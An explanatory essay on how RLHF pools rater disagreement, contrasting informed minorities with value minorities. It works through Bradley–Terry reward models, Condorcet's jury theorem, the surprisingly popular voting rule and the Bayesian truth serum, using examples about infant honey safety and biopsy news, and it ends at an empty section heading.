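# Telling Correct Minority Judgments from Minority Values in Human Feedback

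## What can it mean when a few raters disagree with the rest?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for adapting a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to what people want. People called raters judge the model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers like the ones they judged better. Raters often disagree. When they do, the smaller group may know something the larger group does not, in which case it makes sense to overrule the majority, or it may want something different, in which case it makes sense to keep both views. The subject is difficult mainly because the recorded votes can look exactly the same in both cases.

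### From ratings to rewards

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of current practice, describes the usual procedure in three stages. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks and can then give any answer a numerical score. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers earn high scores, with the reward model standing in for the raters.

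Many reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability rises toward 1 as the gap grows. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. If 100 raters compare the same two answers and 70 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because the formula gives a probability of 0.7 at that gap.

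That number does not depend on why the thirty dissented. The gap is 0.85 whether seventy raters would always choose A and thirty would always choose B, or a hundred like-minded raters would each choose A seven times in ten. The formula treats every split as the second kind, with a single scale of quality and random scatter around it. In the training that follows, the sign of the gap sets the direction (more answers like A, fewer like B), and its size affects only how strong the push is.

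Even the 70/30 split is often lost before training starts, because developers commonly take a majority vote and train on the winning label alone, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences*. The pair above then has one label, "A is better". A larger gap always fits that label better, so the gap keeps growing until some other part of the training limits it. According to Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) in *Position*, a paper on disagreement in labelled data, the major public preference datasets either use a single rater per item or publish a single consensus label.

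Zhang and colleagues had the individual ratings for two datasets, one of about 10,000 answer pairs with four raters each and one of about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside ties and mild differences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers then trained reward models on these ratings and tested them on 500 fresh pairs from each dataset. One model was trained on pooled labels to predict the raters' helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. When the raters agreed on a winner, its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the scores still differed by 1.34 points. Training on every individual rating did not remove this large gap. A real reward model generalises from a few ratings per pair,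 so it may not give a contested pair the modest gap that the formula prescribes.

### What a dissenting rating can express

Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the procedure: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the ratings recovers the truth when raters differ. Each assumption can fail, so a rating that goes against the majority can mean quite different things.

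The dissenter may have better information, for instance because they recognise a medical error that the others missed. They may also have different values, tastes or priorities, or read the question differently. For example, one prompt in the data of Zhang and colleagues is an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the system introduces itself as a server in prose, and in the other it prints the command line that such a server would show. Raters with the same knowledge and tastes can disagree about which answer is better, because the prompt permits both interpretations. Rating instructions can be just as ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

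Some ratings are noise. A rater may misclick, skim the instructions, or have no settled preference and mark an answer because the form requires one. Survey researchers have documented the last of these for decades in people's answers about politics.

Showing the same rater the same pair twice helps identify slips and absent preferences, which should tend to produce different answers the second time. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, as Ghafouri and colleagues concede. The same reasoning extends beyond their case to raters who know a relevant fact or dislike bluntness, since both the knowledge and the dislike persist. Consistency checks can therefore filter out noise, but they can't distinguish knowledge from values.

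### Belief and attitude

In a 1948 essay reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963), the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguishes "disagreement in belief" from "disagreement in attitude". Two doctors who dispute the cause of an illness disagree in belief, and their beliefs cannot both be true. Two men who plan to dine together disagree in attitude if one wants to go to a restaurant that the other dislikes, and they cannot both get what they want.

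Human feedback resembles the dinner example, where the two men clash only because they plan to eat together. Raters with different tastes in tone clash because they share a single reward model, and they would not if each could have a separate system.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would still disagree if they agreed on the facts. Stevenson imagines a union and a company arguing over wages, where part of the quarrel may concern the cost of living or the company's earnings. Suppose the two sides came to agree on all of that. The quarrel would end if their differing beliefs had sustained it, but continue if their differing attitudes had. Stevenson thought it at least logically possible for two people to share every belief, make no error of reasoning, overlook no evidence and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social status. He declined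 to say how often this happens.

A factual disagreement would end if both sides had the same true information and reasoned well from it. A value disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on all the relevant facts. An informed minority is a smaller group that is right on a factual matter because it has information the majority lacks, and a value minority is a smaller group that answers differently because it has different values, tastes or priorities. Philosophers who hold that moral claims are true or false may object that a value minority could be mistaken. The definitions don't depend on whether these philosophers are right, as long as "facts" means ordinary facts, such as those about toxins, doses and outcomes.

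Stevenson also notes that attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. So a rater's strong preference may rest entirely on a factual mistake. Stevenson adds that a dispute about people's attitudes is a dispute in belief. Two people who differ over whether most voters will favour a tax disagree about a fact, whatever they think of the tax. Similarly, a rater answering "Which answer do you prefer?" expresses an attitude, while a rater answering "Which answer would most users prefer?" expresses a belief, which can be wrong.

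### Honey, bad news and risk

Three questions about AI answers will serve as a running example.

In the first, a parent asks whether a ten-month-old may have honey. One answer says that honey is natural and safe, and the other says to wait until the child's first birthday. The second is correct. WHO, the World Health Organization, warns parents and caregivers not to give honey before the age of one, because it can carry spores of the bacterium that causes botulism, and these can germinate in an infant's gut and release toxins. Yet most parents who ignore the warning will see no harm. In most children older than about six months the gut's natural defences stop the spores from growing, and the California Department of Public Health's *When to Avoid Honey* says that not every jar contains spores and that one exposure is not usually considered risky. A rater who brought up three healthy children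 on honey has honest experience that points to the wrong answer. (To keep the question factual, "safe" has to mean something fixed, such as "in line with standing medical advice". Otherwise raters could agree about the spores and still differ over how small a risk counts as safe.)

The people who know a relevant fact can easily be a minority. *An Exploratory Study of Honey Consumption Preferences*, a survey in Kosovo, found that 48.5% of participants were unaware of the risk of infant botulism and only 14.1% were highly aware of it. In Turkey, *The roles of health literacy in parents' honey use* reports that a considerable number of parents had begun giving honey before their child's first birthday. These people were not rating AI answers, and someone unaware of the risk would not necessarily say that honey is safe for infants. Still, it is easy to imagine a panel where most raters prefer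 the wrong answer.

In the second question, someone asks what a bad biopsy result means. Two answers give the same medical facts but differ in tone. One states the prognosis in its first sentence, and the other leads up to it gently. Raters who know everything about the disease and how patients take such news can still prefer different answers.

In the third, raters must say whether an answer is "too risky" to give. Take an answer that explains how to come off a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. Each rater's verdict depends on a factual judgment about how likely harm is and a value judgment about how much risk the answer's benefits justify. Suppose the true chance of harm is 2%, and consider four hypothetical raters.

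| Rater | Believes the chance of harm is | Would accept a chance of up to | Verdict now | Verdict on learning it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | too risky | too risky |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1% | acceptable | too risky |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% | too risky | too risky |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5% | acceptable | acceptable |

Raters 1 and 3 cast the same vote, rater 1 from knowledge and rater 3 from caution. Raters 2 and 4 also vote alike, but only rater 2 would change sides on learning the true figure. If most of the majority resembles rater 2, then "too risky" ought to win even though only a minority chose it, but if most of it resembles rater 4, the true figure won't settle the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes Stevenson's example of this last kind, in which a mother does not want her son to play football because of the dangers, and the son agrees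 with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

### Why trust a majority at all?

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) is a mathematical argument for siding with the majority. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

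If each voter is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the chance that at least two of three voters are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. With 17 or more voters, the majority is right more than 80% of the time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*. If each voter is right only 55% of the time, it takes 71 voters to reach the same level.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than one rater picked at random when p is below one half, and adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority vote of 17 is right less than 20% of the time.

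Over a broad range of questions, people probably do no worse than a coin flip. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters share evidence, language and habits of thought, so on some questions the same misleading evidence leads most of them to the wrong answer. The article gives a more realistic version of the theorem, in which the accuracy of a very large group approaches the probability that the shared evidence points toward the truth, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence misleads on one question in five and helps on the rest, no number of raters will raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. The honey question looks like one where the evidence misleads, at least for raters who go by what happened to their own children.

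All of this assumes that one option is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judgments of taste may have no correct option, in which case the theorem does not apply. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the blunt biopsy answer, the count shows how common that preference is but is no evidence that the other 30 are wrong.

### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to average away the judgments of a minority that is right. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that majority voting can discard the judgments of the people who know most about the matter, and reject the common assumption that disagreement deserves attention only on subjective tasks. If 70 raters prefer the reassuring honey answer and 30 reject it, the fitted gap of 0.85 favours the bad advice, and training pushes the system toward giving it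 to any parent who asks.

The opposite mistake is to treat one set of values as an error. A developer makes it by dropping raters who often dissent, assuming they are careless, when some of them just prefer gentler answers. A developer can also make this mistake about the majority. Suppose they apply a method for finding truths that most people miss to the biopsy question. If the method favours the gentle answer, the seventy raters who preferred the other answer will appear to be wrong, even though they were only expressing their taste.

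Guarding against either mistake tends to make the other more likely. Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve disagreement as valuable in itself, except for errors, by which they mean careless labels, misunderstood instructions and interface faults. They grant that these errors are hard to separate from legitimate variation in practice. But a rater who reads the honey question carefully and sincerely believes the reassuring answer has made none of these errors. A dataset built on their plan would keep the votes of the thirty raters who know about botulism and the seventy who do not, and the votes alone would not show which group to believe.

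## How can a crowd's votes reveal a truth that most of the crowd gets wrong?

Votes on the honey question show how many raters prefer the reassuring answer, but not how many would have preferred it if honey really were safe for babies. If 90% would have, then 70% is low and counts as evidence against the majority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) turned this idea into a voting rule that also requires respondents to estimate how everyone else will answer.

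### The surprisingly popular rule

For a question with two possible answers, the surprisingly popular (SP) rule has four steps.

1. Each respondent votes for the answer they think is more likely to be right.
2. Each respondent also gives a vote prediction, an estimate of what share of the other respondents will choose each answer.
3. The organiser calculates each answer's actual share of the votes and the average of all the predictions for it.
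4. The organiser chooses the answer whose actual share is higher than its average predicted share.

Suppose 65% of people vote "yes" and, on average, people predict that 75% will. Then 35% vote "no", more than the predicted 25%, so the rule selects "no" even though most people voted "yes".

The main example in the paper is the question "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, yes or no?" The capital is Harrisburg, but most respondents said yes, probably because they recalled only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. The people who said no probably knew about Harrisburg. Those who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who voted no expected to be outnumbered, so both groups predicted many yes votes. The actual yes vote fell short of the average prediction, so the rule correctly selected no.

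To explain why this should happen in general, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds: the actual one, and a counterfactual one in which Philadelphia is the capital. In the counterfactual world 90% of people vote "yes," but in the actual world only 60% do, because some people know the real capital. Respondents know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual "yes" vote is 60%, below the predictions, so "no" is more popular than predicted and wins.

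McCoy's doctoral thesis, *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (2018), also considers what would happen in the same example if Philadelphia were the capital. Suppose the average prediction is that 80% will vote yes. In that case 90% would have voted yes, more than predicted, so the method would have chosen yes. A majority vote gives yes whether or not Philadelphia is the capital, so the organiser can't use it to tell which is true. The average prediction works as a threshold because it lies between the 60% and the 90%, and the organiser doesn't need to know either figure in advance, or any geography, to use it.

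### Two polls that confidence cannot tell apart

A more familiar remedy is to ask people how sure they are and give the surer ones more weight. That works only if the people who are right are also sufficiently more confident, and on the Philadelphia question the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also construct two imaginary polls, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), in which weighting answers by confidence can't help even if every respondent reasons perfectly.

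In each poll, everyone starts with the same probability that the answer is yes, called the common prior. It represents what everybody knows, such as that Philadelphia is a big city. Each respondent then receives a signal, a private piece of evidence that leads them to vote yes or no. They all know how common each signal would be if the answer were yes and if it were no.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
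|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Actual share voting yes** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| Yes voters' confidence in yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No voters' confidence in no | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes voters' prediction of the yes share | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| No voters' prediction of the yes share | 5/7 | 1/4 |
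| **Average prediction of the yes share** | **17/21 (81%)** | **5/12 (42%)** |

The confidences follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In the Philadelphia poll, the chance that yes is true and a voter gets a yes signal is 7/12 × 20/21, or 5/9. The chance that no is true and a voter still gets a yes signal is 5/12 × 2/3, or 5/18. The first figure is twice the second, so a yes voter is 2/3 confident in yes. In the Columbia poll, the two figures are 2/9 and 1/9, so a yes voter is again 2/3 confident.

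An organiser who collects only votes and confidences therefore gets identical data from both polls. Any formula applied to those data must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. Adding up the confidence on each side gives yes both times, which is wrong for Philadelphia, while choosing the side with the higher average confidence gives no both times, which is wrong for Columbia. Averaging everyone's probability for yes gives exactly one half, which picks neither side.

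Predictions separate the polls. A Philadelphia yes voter thinks there is a 2/3 chance that yes is true, in which case 20/21 of people will vote yes, and a 1/3 chance that it is false, in which case 2/3 will. The prediction is

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7.

A no voter weights the same two vote shares by 1/6 and 5/6, and so predicts that 5/7 of respondents will vote yes. Since two-thirds of respondents are yes voters, the average prediction is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7, or about 81%. Only 67% vote yes, so the rule selects no. In the Columbia poll, 67% also vote yes, but the average prediction is about 42%, so the rule selects yes.

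Theorem 1 in the paper's supplement generalises the example by showing that the votes and confidences of any number of ideal respondents are compatible with any of the answers being correct. The proof shows how to build, for any chosen answer, an imaginary poll in which that answer is true and the data are exactly the same. The prior this requires for the chosen answer is found by dividing each group's share of the vote by the probability the group gives to that answer, adding the results, and taking the reciprocal. With the votes and confidences in the table, choosing yes gives (2/3)/(2/3) + (1/3)/(1/6) = 3, so the prior for yes must be 1/3, as in the Columbia poll. Choosing no gives (2/3)/(1/3) + (1/3)/(5/6) = 2.4, so the prior for no must be 5/12, as in the Philadelphia poll.

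### Why the true answer beats its prediction

Theorem 2 shows that when ideal respondents choose between two answers, they on average underestimate the vote for the correct one, unless everyone votes for it.

The true answer gets more votes than it would if it were false. People who vote for an answer have seen evidence that makes them think it more probable than its opponents do. Averaged over all the signals people might receive, their probabilities must equal the prior, so the answer's supporters must be above the prior and its opponents below. A vote for an answer is therefore evidence for it, so by Bayes' rule such votes are more common when the answer is true. In the Philadelphia poll, a third of respondents correctly vote no, whereas only one in 21 would if Philadelphia were the capital.

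Unlike Condorcet's model, this one does not require the true answer to win a majority. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) compare it with an earlier voting model by the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, which assumes that most people receive the signal pointing to the truth. McCoy and Prelec assume only that a signal pointing to an answer is more common when that answer is true than when it is false. In their example, 80% of people receive a signal for A if A is true, and 70% still receive it if B is true. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, someone who receives this signal thinks A is about 53% likely and votes for it. If B is true, 70% of the group therefore votes for the wrong answer, even though everyone has reasoned correctly.

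The second step is to show that the average prediction underestimates the true answer's vote share. Each respondent's prediction is a weighted average of the vote share in the actual world and the share in the counterfactual one. For the true answer, the actual share is larger, so respondents predict too low a figure unless they are certain of the truth and give the counterfactual world no weight.

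A restatement of the theorem in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) puts the four quantities in order:

yes share if no is true < no voters' prediction < yes voters' prediction < yes share if yes is true.

These are 67%, 71%, 86% and 95% in the Philadelphia poll, and 17%, 25%, 50% and 67% in the Columbia poll. The actual vote is at one end of each range and the predictions fall between the two ends, so comparing the vote with the predictions shows whether the vote is at the high or low end.

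The ordering also implies that people who give an answer expect more agreement with it than people who reject it do. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. McCoy and Prelec cite a study in which students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a sign reading "Repent" predicted that 61% of others would agree too, while those who refused predicted 30%. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that this need not be an error, because one's own reaction is a sample of one from the population. Respondents in the model reason in much the same way, so the effect is no objection to the rule.

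### More than two answers

With three or more answers, several can beat their predictions at once. For this case Prelec and colleagues propose a different score, the prediction-normalised vote. For an answer k it is

V(k) = (share voting for k) × Σᵢ (k voters' prediction for i) / (i voters' prediction for k),

where the sum runs over all the answers, including k itself, for which the ratio is 1. The answer with the highest score wins. The organiser now has to average the predictions separately for each group of voters.

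On the Philadelphia numbers, V(yes) = 2/3 × (1 + (1/7)/(5/7)) = 0.8 and V(no) = 1/3 × (1 + (5/7)/(1/7)) = 2, so "no" wins again. The sum in the formula is the reciprocal of k's expected share of the vote before anyone knows which world is actual. In this poll, that expected share is 5/6 for "yes", and 2/3 divided by 5/6 is 0.8. So V(k) is the ratio of an answer's actual support to the support expected from the common prior alone.

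The score also ranks the groups by the probability they gave the true answer, even though the organiser doesn't know which answer is true. People who voted no gave the true answer a probability of 5/6, and people who voted yes gave it 1/3. The first probability is 2.5 times the second, the same ratio as 2 to 0.8.

Theorem 3 shows that the correct answer has the highest score, under the additional assumption that the people who vote for an answer give it more probability than anyone else does. This assumption can fail when there are three answers. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) gives an example in which the first answer's supporters give it a probability of 40%, while the second answer's supporters give the first 45% and their own 54%. When the first answer is true, the second gets a higher score. Choosing the answer whose vote share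 exceeds its predicted share by the most also fails in this example.

Their alternative asks people for a probability for each answer, and asks at least some of them to predict the group's average probabilities. From these reports the organiser calculates, for each answer, what the average should be if that answer were true, then picks the answer whose calculated average is closest to the observed one. In a large population this works for any finite number of answers under fairly weak conditions, but respondents have to provide much more information than a vote.

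The rule is even harder to apply to rankings. Five AI answers can be ranked in 120 orders, and a direct extension of the rule would require a predicted share for each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) reduces the task to predicting only the others' top choice or a single ranking, and introduces a new method for combining these partial reports.

### What has to be true of the respondents

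The theorems assume ideal reasoners, but with two answers the rule can still work when people reason quite imperfectly. It gives the right result as long as the average prediction falls between the two possible vote shares. Predictions stay within that range even if people skip the weighted average and simply predict the vote in the world they think more likely, or if they give their own opinion too little weight as evidence about others. McCoy found that between half and three-quarters of respondents underweighted their own opinion in this way, depending on the study.

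Someone who finds the prediction task too hard may just enter 50%. If everyone does this, the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. In the Philadelphia poll, if yes and no voters were equally likely to do this, about 46% of the group would have to do it before the average predicted yes vote fell below the actual yes vote and the wrong answer won.

Misjudging what other people believe does more damage. McCoy singles out the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to assume that others know it too. In the honey question, 70 out of 100 raters choose the reassuring answer. Suppose those 70 expect 85% of raters to agree with them, while the other 30 know about botulism. If the 30 realise that most people don't, and predict that 75% will choose the reassuring answer, the average prediction is 82%. The actual share is lower, at 70%, so the rule overturns the majority. But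 if the 30 think the danger is common knowledge and predict 30%, the average falls to 68.5%, just below the actual share, and the reassuring answer wins as the surprisingly popular one.

The rule can tolerate larger prediction errors when the truth has a larger effect on the vote. In McCoy and Prelec's example, 80% or 70% vote for A, depending on the truth, and the average prediction is about 75% in either case, so a shared error of just over five points in the wrong direction reverses the result. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for their own method, which can tolerate errors that don't cancel out across people, provided that the average errors under any two answers add up to less than the difference between the group's average beliefs under those answers.

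A crowd's votes can't reveal the truth if the truth has no effect on how people vote. Suppose 70% of raters would call honey safe whether or not it was. Ideal respondents would predict 70%, and any gap between votes and predictions would be due to chance.

The theorems also assume that people's signals are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues make a weaker version of this assumption, and note that it would poorly fit a political question on which everyone relies on the same few unreliable news sources. As with a majority vote, adding respondents doesn't remove an error they share.

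The least realistic assumption is probably that everyone shares a common prior and knows how common each signal would be. McCoy illustrates the problem with his "crazy, secret sect objection". A sect's leader has told the members that the world will end tomorrow. In a worldwide survey, they all say that it will, and nobody outside the sect expects so many people to say so, so "the world will end" becomes the surprisingly popular answer. McCoy suggests that the members may have extra information that happens to be false, or that the outsiders may be wrong about how common such beliefs are, so that the two groups no longer share one model of the world. Either way, a small group with an unexpected false belief can produce the same pattern as a small group with unexpected knowledge. For example, raters who had all read the same mistaken health article could look just like the raters who know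 about botulism.

Sample size matters too, since the proofs assume infinitely many respondents. In computer simulations of ideal respondents by Prelec and colleagues, individuals were right 75% of the time and majority votes 86% of the time, while the SP rule was almost always right in large groups and good but imperfect in small ones. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) examines groups of just two experts, where predictions about each other often aren't enough to determine which answer is true. The preference datasets described earlier have panels nearly that small, with three to five raters per item. With four raters, the 60%/90% coin, and an average prediction that stays at 80%, yes wins only if all four vote for it. When yes is true, that happens 66% of the time, so the rule is wrong in about a third of such cases. When no is true, the rule is wrong 13%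 of the time.

Finally, the model assumes that each possible answer corresponds to a possible state of the world, and that exactly one of those states is actual. The blunt and gentle biopsy answers don't correspond to states of the world. The organiser can still carry out all four steps on them, and one answer will come out ahead, but the theorems give no reason to call it correct.

Even when every assumption holds, Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the evidence respondents have. If that evidence is incomplete or misleading, the best answer may be false. They suggest making this explicit in the question, for instance by asking whether a large rise in global temperature is more likely than not "given current evidence". The rule can amplify knowledge that only a few respondents have, but at least one of them must have it. In the Kosovo survey, about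 14% of participants were highly aware of the risk of infant botulism. If the same were true of raters, more than half of randomly chosen panels of four would include no one who was highly aware of the risk.

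## Can raters be paid to report an unpopular view honestly?

The surprisingly popular rule, like any other method that starts from ratings, works only if people vote honestly. But raters who expect to be in the minority may have a reason to hide their view. If a company pays a bonus for matching other raters, or drops raters who often dissent, someone who prefers the gentle biopsy answer can earn more by marking the blunt one. The recorded votes will then look more unanimous than the raters are, and no later analysis of those votes can recover the missing dissent.

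Because matters of taste have no answer key, economists and computer scientists have designed payments that depend on how each person's report compares with other people's. This approach is called peer prediction. In some versions raters must also predict other people's votes, while others need only the ratings.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a payment rule called the Bayesian truth serum (BTS). Each respondent gives an answer and a vote prediction, and receives a score for each. The score for giving answer k is

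log (actual share giving k / average predicted share for k).

The average here is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n predictions. The score is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The surprisingly popular rule uses nearly the same comparison to choose an answer, but here it determines what each person earns.

The score for the prediction is

Σₖ (actual share of k) × log (own predicted share of k / actual share of k).

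The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. A respondent's total is the sum of the two scores, and the organiser can give the prediction score more or less weight. With equal weights, all respondents' totals add up to zero, so one respondent can gain only if others lose.

Suppose, for example, that raters know either 40% or 20% of them prefer the gentle biopsy answer, so it is a minority taste either way, and they consider the two cases equally likely at first. A rater who prefers the gentle answer has some evidence that the taste is fairly common. By Bayes' rule, they give the 40% case a probability of 2/3 and predict that about 33% of raters will choose the gentle answer. A rater who prefers the blunt answer gives the 40% case a probability of 3/7 and predicts about 29%. If everyone reports honestly, the scores (using natural logarithms) are as follows.

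| | If 40% prefer gentle | If 20% prefer gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted share for gentle | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| Score for answering "gentle" | +0.275 | −0.388 |
| Score for answering "blunt" | −0.147 | +0.127 |
| Probability of this case for a rater who prefers gentle | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of this case for a rater who prefers blunt | 3/7 | 4/7 |

A rater who prefers the gentle answer and reports it expects a payment of 2/3 × 0.275 − 1/3 × 0.388, or +0.054. If they reported "blunt" instead, they would expect −0.055. A rater who prefers the blunt answer expects +0.010 for reporting it and −0.104 for switching. Both therefore do better by reporting honestly, even though the first rater is certain to be in the minority. Under a scheme that paid +1 for matching a random rater and −1 for not matching, the minority rater would expect −0.33 for honesty and +0.33 for switching.

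The prediction score is small in this example. In the 40% case, predicting 33% lowers a rater's score by 0.010, and predicting 29% lowers it by 0.030. The prediction score is meant to make people predict carefully, because the answer scores depend on those predictions.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why this works in general, using a survey question about whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so expect the practice to be more common than people who haven't, and both groups can foresee this difference. Someone who has exaggerated will therefore think the average prediction is too low, because it includes the lower guesses of honest taxpayers, and will expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. An honest taxpayer can reason the same way about "no". Each only has to treat their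 own answer as evidence about other people, as in the false consensus effect described earlier, and can still believe that answer is unpopular.

### Sincere answers and correct answers

The "truth" in the serum's name means sincerity. Weaver and Prelec compare the serum to a school test on which two students reach different answers. They can't both be right, but each does best by giving the answer they believe. Likewise, a low score doesn't show that a respondent lied.

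This makes the serum suitable for tastes as well as facts, but it also means the organiser can't tell the two apart from the scores. In the earlier honey example, if the raters who know about botulism realise that most others don't, the correct answer gets 30% of the votes against an average prediction of about 17%, and scores +0.54. The gentle biopsy answer, which is a matter of taste, scores +0.27 if 40% of raters prefer it. Both scores are positive because both answers were more common than people predicted.

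The serum's incentive to be honest also depends on raters being uncertain about how common each view is. If everyone knew that exactly 30% of raters preferred the gentle answer, everyone would predict 30% and both answers would score log 1 = 0. A minority rater would then earn as much by lying as by reporting their view honestly.

The scoring formula can also fail on small panels. If an organiser scores each of four raters against the other three, a lone dissenter's answer has a share of zero among the others, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The organiser would have to change the formula or collect many more ratings per item than the preference datasets described earlier contain.

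Finally, honesty is a rater's best strategy only if the rater believes that the others are honest and predict well. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the theory also permits other stable patterns of behaviour, and that people who give the same answer often make quite different predictions, although the theory requires their predictions to match. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the serum works on real people.

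### Tests with invented names

Nobody can directly observe whether someone is reporting a taste sincerely. Weaver and Prelec avoided this problem by asking people which names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. Someone who claimed to know an invented politician was boasting, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 people said whether they recognised each of 72 items, 24 of them fake. The top-scoring third of participants in the serum groups won $25 each, as did a random third in the other groups. Half of the participants could also earn ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The second experiment had 117 people and 60 items, 20 of them fake. The bonus for claiming an item was raised to 25 cents, and participants saw what they had earned after each answer.

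| Share of fake items that people claimed to recognise | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No serum, no bonus for claiming | 20% | 24% |
| No serum, bonus for claiming | 42% | 55% |
| Serum, no bonus for claiming | 14% | 13% |
| Serum, bonus for claiming | 14% | 16% |

The serum did not just make people say "no" more often. In the first experiment, people recognised 57% of the real items with it and 58% without it (excluding the group that had only the bonus for claiming). With the serum, they also spent about seven and a half minutes on the questionnaire instead of six and a half, which suggests that part of the improvement came from greater care.

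Even with the serum, many people claimed to know a few of the fake items. In the second experiment, 54% of the participants who had the serum but no bonus claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Weaver and Prelec think that many of them sincerely mistook these for similar real things. Paying people to be sincere can't correct a sincere mistake, including one about honey.

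The serum's formula also rewards exaggeration if enough people exaggerate and the others don't foresee it. In the first experiment, the group with a bonus for claiming and no serum claimed fakes more often than it predicted. If the organisers had paid that group by the formula, claiming a fake would have earned more on average than denying it (+0.23 against +0.08).

It is less clear whether the scoring changed people's answers or the instructions were enough. Participants in the first experiment were told that honest answers score higher, and that an MIT professor had invented the method and published it in *Science*. They saw no scores until the end, so they could only have been responding to that promise. In the second experiment, among people who had both the serum and the bonus for claiming to recognise items, the share of fakes they claimed to recognise fell by about 18 percentage points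 over the 60 items, which suggests they were learning from the payments.

A third experiment tested the payments without the promise. Its 27 participants heard only that their earnings would depend on their own and earlier participants' responses, with no mention of honesty. They too claimed fewer fakes as the survey went on. Over the last quarter, they claimed fewer than either comparison group from the second experiment, though the difference from the serum group could be due to chance. The payments can therefore change behaviour on their own. But the payments were fixed in advance using scores from the second experiment, so participants only had to notice that claiming obscure names lost them money, without having to work out or trust that honesty pays.

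A fourth experiment compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups received 15 cents for each item they claimed. The oath group claimed 52% of the fakes and the serum group 21%. The experiment had no group without the serum or the oath, so it can't show whether the oath had any effect.

The last experiment comes closest to the problem of an unpopular view. Weaver and Prelec asked 121 people, of whom they kept 114, to vote on donating $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency, with the majority's choice applying to everyone. In favour were 44% when the money was real and 76% when the vote was hypothetical, presumably because supporting the arts sounds good and a hypothetical vote cost them nothing. With the serum, support in the hypothetical vote was 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with the scoring first.

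The instructions probably explain most of this effect, since people without practice had seen no scores. The formula paid more for voting in favour (+0.35) than against (−0.10), so those who voted against were not choosing the better-paid answer. They may have believed the promise that honesty pays, or they may have thought harder because they also had to predict the vote. Weaver and Prelec mention an earlier study, by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, in which the serum reduced this kind of bias without eliminating it.

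Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) also used the serum where they could not check the answers, to estimate how common questionable research practices are in psychology. The serum is harder to use in such surveys because the organiser has to link payments to answers, which makes anonymity difficult. Weaver and Prelec suggest that for stigmatised behaviour, anonymity may encourage honesty more than money does. A rater with an unusual taste in AI answers has less to hide, but may still worry about a supervisor who sees every rating.

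### Payments that need no predictions

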